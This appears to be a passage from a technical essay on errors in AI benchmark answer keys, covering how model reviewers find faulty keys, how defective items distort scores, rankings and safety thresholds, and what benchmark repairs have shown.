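A reviewer that has to find faults may also find them in sound questions. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, therefore adds a second reviewer instructed to defend the answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 first answered each of 612 multiple-choice questions and then judged the key, without seeing any other model's answer. It flagged 136 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. The second reviewer examined every flag and agreed with 125 of them.

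The high rate of agreement could mean that Claude's flags were accurate, or that both reviewers made the same mistakes. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flagged questions when the study came out.

The choice of questions is the most useful part of the design. Twelve models had already taken the test, and the 612 questions came from three groups:

- 445 on which the four leading models disagreed with one another
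- 107 that all twelve models got wrong
- 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right

The researchers shuffled the groups together so that Claude could not tell which questions other models had found difficult. On 94 of the 107 questions that no model got right, at least eight models gave the same answer. The flag stood for 59 of these 94 (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 in the first group (13%). Agreement on an answer marked wrong is thus a much better sign of a bad key than disagreement among good models, which often just means that a question is hard.

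The 60 questions that everyone got right provide a small check on the errors a search for disagreement would miss. The two larger groups account for at least 119 of the 125 flags, so at most 6 of the 60 had a flag that was upheld. That is reassuring, but the share could still be as high as 10%, and these questions may be a large part of the test.

#### Faults in scoring

Model reviewers are also good at spotting scoring faults, such as the rejection of "$7.00", because they can read the responses as well as the answer key. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid. They report a precision of 98%, which can't be quite right, because with 30 invalid questions a single false alarm would lower the precision to 97% or less. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly.

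28 of the 30 were scoring faults. Only about one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous, so the result provides almost no evidence of how well o1 can find wrong keys.

### When the check and the key have the same origin

A check can repeat an error in the answer key if both rely on the same material. Suppose a medical score gives a point to patients aged 65 or over, but the program that calculates the keys gives it only to those over 65. The key for a patient who is exactly 65 will be one point too low. A reviewer that runs the same program will get the same result and approve the key, and so will one that reads the same wrong rule in the program's documentation. A better model doesn't help, because the rule it receives is wrong.

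The same thing can happen at each step in making an answer key. If GPT-4 misread a patient's age, a reviewer can catch the mistake by reading the original case, but will repeat it if it starts from GPT-4's list of facts. If GPT-3.5 chose a score that doesn't apply to the patient, recalculating it won't help, so the reviewer needs to be able to say that the question makes no sense.

Ye and colleagues' second stage avoids most of these problems. Gemini started from the original case, looked up the scoring rule independently and could decline to answer. But all five attempts used Gemini, so they could all misread the same laboratory result. Adding a model from another company would help somewhat, though different models also make some of the same mistakes.

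Tests based on a written policy have the same weakness. Suppose a test for the ferry company's customer service agents covers the rule that passengers can get a refund "up to 24 hours before departure". A generator misreads this to mean that passengers must ask within the last 24 hours, and repeats the mistake in a summary of the rules that it writes for the answer key. A reviewer that sees only the summary will find that every answer in the key follows from it. The reviewer has to read the company's own wording to notice that the summary reverses the rule.

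Checking the original document can settle a dispute in favor of either side. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests how models handle terms whose meaning depends on a particular contract or online community. In a review of 27 of its items, the source supported the key in 10. Another 14 were defective or lacked a sufficient source, and three were borderline. In one defective item, the key says that a contract grants no rights to user guides and technical manuals, although the contract explicitly grants rights to "Documentation". Another item relies on a blacked-out appendix, so no reviewer could have found the answer.

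The researchers removed the 14 bad items and left the remaining keys unchanged. They don't claim that the unreviewed keys are correct. For 24 of the original 80 questions, neither of two models could find a single answer that the source supported. Those questions may be defective, or the models may have missed something, and a person would have to read the documents to find out.

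## How much do the remaining errors distort scores and rankings?

Filters and inspections leave some defective items in almost any test. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on the sound items and on the defective ones:

score = (1 − *K*) × accuracy on sound items + *K* × *s*

*K* is the defect rate, and *s* is the share of defective items on which the model's answer matches the key. If *K* is 5%, *s* is 20%, and the model answers 90% of the sound items correctly, it scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5%.

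The value of *s* depends on the kind of defect. If the key is wrong, a model that is strong in the subject will hardly ever match it. If an item reveals its answer, nearly every model matches the key, so the defect raises scores. Ambiguous items fall in between, because a model can often pick the answer the writer intended.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) provide figures for estimating *s*. They cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks written mostly by people, and compared the number of errors that models made before and after. In 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they found 27 flawed ones, including one that mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. Cleaning the sample lowered the average number of errors only from 10.1 to 5.2, so models had matched the key on about 82% of the flawed problems. In SVAMP, a set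 of simpler arithmetic problems, 30 flawed items accounted for 14.5 of the average model's errors, so models matched only about half of those keys.

### A ceiling for strong models

Even a perfect solver loses points on defective items. The table shows what five models would score on a test where 5% of the items are defective, assuming each model matches the key on a fifth of those items.

| Accuracy on sound items | Test score | Share of lost points due to defects |
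|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 46% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

As a model improves, flawed items account for a larger share of its lost points, so those points are a poorer measure of its ability. A model that improves from 95% to 99% on sound items makes 80% fewer mistakes on them, but on a test that also contains flawed items, its lost points fall by only 43%.

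In the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, flawed questions caused 5% of the models' errors on MMLU high school mathematics, 48% on GSM8K, 77% on SVAMP and 91% on HotpotQA, a reading test. The high school questions had few flaws and were hard enough that most errors were the models' own mistakes.

### BenchMaker's argument about rankings

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may not care about the ceiling, since it lowers both scores. Yuan and colleagues make this argument for BenchMaker, where a hand check had found 7.5% of the items defective. They assume that both models match the key equally often on defective items. The term *K* × *s* is then the same for both and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

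observed gap = (1 − *K*) × gap on sound items

The observed gap is smaller than the real one but has the same sign. To judge whether it could be due to chance, Yuan and colleagues calculate

*z* = (*ā* − *b̄*) × √*N* / √(*ā*(1 − *ā*) + *b̄*(1 − *b̄*))

where *ā* and *b̄* are the two observed scores and *N* is the number of items. Correcting for defects would divide both the gap and its margin of error by 1 − *K*, so *K* cancels. They conclude that defects don't affect the significance of a ranking, as long as they favor neither model.

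Defective items make a test less likely to show a significant difference between two models. Suppose one model is right on 85% of sound items and another on 80%. A flawless test with about 900 items has an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. If 10% of the items are defective, the expected gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. That alone multiplies the number of items needed by 1/0.9², or 1.23, to about 1,110.

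Comparing strong models takes more items than the factor of 1.23 implies, because wrong keys also pull their scores toward 50%, where scores vary more by chance. If both models' answers match a fifth of the defective keys, they score 78.5% and 74%, and the developer needs about 1,400 items. For models that score near 50% anyway, the factor is about right.

The formula for *z* also treats the two models as if they took different tests. In practice they answer the same items, and comparing their answers item by item is more sensitive. Suppose that on 1,000 items, model A is right on 80 that B misses and B is right on 50 that A misses, for scores of 80% and 77%. The formula gives *z* = 1.63, but comparing only the 130 items on which they differ gives *z* = (80 − 50)/√130 = 2.63.

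Yuan and colleagues also make a slip in the last step. They give the probability that the higher-scoring model is really better as 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *z* = 1.63 that is 5%, which would mean that model is almost certainly worse. They must have meant Φ(*z*), which is 95%.

### When the worse model wins

The assumption that both models do equally well on defective items fails if one of them wrote the keys. Suppose 10% of the items have wrong keys, and model A, the generator, is compared with model B.

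| | Accuracy on sound items | Match with wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (generator) | 80% | 80% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 80 = 80% |
| Model B | 85% | 20% | 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 20 = 78.5% |

Model B scores 5 points higher than model A on the sound items but 1.5 points lower on the full test. A longer test makes this worse, because adding items doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 items, the corrected formula gives a 99.6% probability that A is the better model.

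The two models swap ranks once the defect rate exceeds 7.7%, and they would practically tie at BenchMaker's rate of 7.5%. The type of error in this example is realistic, because self-bias in BenchMaker's tests came mostly from wrong keys, but the 60-point gap in matching is an assumption.

Defective keys can hide a real lead of up to *K*/(1 − *K*) times the difference in how often the two models match those keys. The table gives this limit in percentage points.

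| Defect rate | Matching differs by 20 points | By 60 points | By 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

Developers rarely know how often each model matches the defective keys, but they can still limit how much defects could matter. Defective items can add at most the defect rate to the gap between two scores, so a larger lead can't come from defects alone. If inspectors have found no defects in a random sample of 150 items, the defect rate is probably below 2%, in which case defects alone can't explain a 3-point lead, though it could still be due to luck in the choice of items.

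*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) applies a similar limit to questions from Taiwanese exams. It puts the noise in the source's answer keys at about 0.1% and warns against reporting differences between models smaller than this on small subsets. Its samples contain up to 150 questions per subject, and one wrong key in a sample of 150 changes a score by 0.7 percentage points.

The wrong answer keys that are easiest to find do the least harm to rankings. In the MMLU study reported by EconoTimes, all 12 models gave the right answer to 61 questions whose keys were wrong. These errors lowered each model's score by 1.1 points and left the ranking unchanged. A wrong key can change the ranking if only some models match it, but a search for questions where every model disagrees with the key misses such keys.

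### What happened when researchers repaired tests

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians, shows how inaccurate absolute scores can be. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, which may explain why so many errors survived the vetting.

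If no model could have been marked correct on any of those faulty problems, the maximum score on the old version would have been 58%. The actual maximum was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Some of that increase may be due to a new model, Claude Fable 5, which took first place, but scores also rise when correct answers are no longer marked wrong. Old and new scores therefore aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old models on the new version.

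Other repairs raised scores without changing the models' order much. Zhai and colleagues' repairs to Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 9 points on average. In *From Small to Large*, deleting the 125 medical questions with doubtful answer keys raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% now scored 89.87% and 89.56%. Some of this stability was to be expected, because at least 59 of the deleted questions were ones that all 12 models had missed, and deleting those can't change the order.

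*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs selected because models had failed to classify them. Accepting a corrected label as well as the original one raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its errors under the original labels were on images where none of those labels was correct.

The original and corrected rankings of 103 models on a sample of these images had a Kendall's *τ* of 0.90. This coefficient is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 5% of pairs, or some 260, swapped. The corrections also overturned a conclusion that doesn't depend on rank. Before the corrections, 22 of the models did 3.7 points worse on these images than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted, and afterwards they did 2.1 points better.

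#### A ranking that fell apart

Correcting the remaining errors sometimes changes rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines BIRD, a test with human-written answer keys in which AI agents turn questions into database queries. Jin and colleagues took 100 random items, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions.

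The agents moved five places on average. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%, and MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth. The original leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to 11th. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means identical orders.

Many of the faulty keys counted duplicates, such as a customer who appeared in two rows. CHESS had often written the correct query and lost the point. SFT CodeS-15B, another agent, made the same mistake as the human annotators on two items and received credit for it. The two agents therefore differed in how often they matched defective keys, whereas the BenchMaker argument assumes that agents match them equally often. An agent can benefit from defective keys without having written the test if it shares the annotators' habits.

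Some of the change in the rankings has other causes. The team also rewrote 19 questions and changed the data behind six items, so the corrected test is partly a different test. The test also has only 100 items, and many agents have similar scores, so a difference of a few points can move an agent several places.

BIRD's defect rate is uncertain. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 34% of 200 random items from the same set, compared with 48% in the sample that Jin and colleagues corrected. Their rate is probably higher in part because they applied stricter standards and also counted unclear output formats. BIRD's makers released an update in November 2025 but changed only 21 of the 68 items that *SALUS* counts as wrong, so a test can still contain many errors after an official update.

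### Why a preserved ranking proves little

A test with many defective items can still rank models perfectly. Suppose 30% of a test's items are defective, and five models answer 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95% of the sound items correctly. If each model's answers match the key on a quarter of the defective items, the models score 35.5%, 46%, 56.5%, 67% and 74% overall. These scores put the models in the right order, and their correlation with the accuracies on the sound items is exactly 1.

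YourBench's agreement with MMLU on the order of eight models is therefore weak evidence that its questions are sound. The same is true of BenchMaker. Yuan and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.966 between its tests and human-written ones across 12 models. These ranged from phi-2 and Vicuna 7B, which are small and old, to the much stronger Qwen-Plus, and almost any test would put such models in roughly the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.966 across 12 models could mean that about five pairs of neighbors in the ranking are swapped.

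None of the 12 was GPT-4o mini, the default generator, so the comparison couldn't reveal whether the generator gains from its own wrong keys.

BenchMaker's results show that a test with a lower correctness score can agree more closely with a human test. In mathematics, the version with the highest correctness score (1.019) had a correlation of 0.838 with the human test. The complete method had a lower correctness score (0.930) but a correlation of 0.935. The complete method's items were harder and more varied, which apparently separated the models better and outweighed the extra errors.

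A high correlation between two rankings is least informative about the top, where people usually look. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared models' places on a leaderboard with their places after a statistical adjustment for noise across benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The adjustment didn't correct any answer keys, so these results don't measure the damage from defective items.

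To check the ranking of two models with close scores, a developer can have people review the items on which the models differ, since only those items affect the gap between them. In the earlier example, that was 130 of the 1,000 items.

### How many errors are too many?

The acceptable defect rate depends on how the developer will use the scores. The limits in this table follow from the formulas above and assume the worst case for how models' answers match defective keys.

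| Use | Acceptable defect rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing between models 15 points apart | About 10% |
| Ordering models 2 points apart | Below 2% |
| Tracking progress over time | About 5%, until models' real error rate gets that low |
| Showing that a score is below a danger threshold | Low enough that score/(1 − *K*) is still below it |
| Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time | Far below 1%, unless people review every failure |

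Tracking progress requires using the same version of the test throughout. Defects also make progress look smaller, because better models match fewer wrong keys, and near the ceiling progress seems to stop. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 99% on sound items while its match with wrong keys falls from 40% to 10%. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, its score rises from 85% to 90.1%, so 9 points of real progress look like 5.

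Wrong answer keys can change a safety decision even if they lower every model's score by the same amount, because these decisions often depend on whether a score crosses a fixed line. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model answers 58% of the sound items correctly, but 20% of the test's keys are wrong, and the model's answers match only a tenth of those. It scores 48.4%, so the developer doesn't add the safeguards. Dividing the score by 1 − *K*, here 0.8, gives 60.5%, the highest accuracy on sound items that is consistent with the score. Since this is above 50%, the test can't rule out that the model is knowledgeable enough to need the safeguards.

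When a high score is supposed to show that a model is safe, developers may blame the test for real failures. Vendrow and colleagues found that people had come to blame the last 5% or so of errors on older benchmarks on faulty questions. After the researchers cleaned the benchmarks, nearly every model they tested in early 2025 still made mistakes on almost every one. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time.

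They found the flawed questions by reading every item that at least one model got wrong. This is practical when models answer almost every item correctly, because few items need reading. But it misses items where every model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, so a developer who needs to show that failures are very rare should also inspect a random sample of the items that all the models got right.
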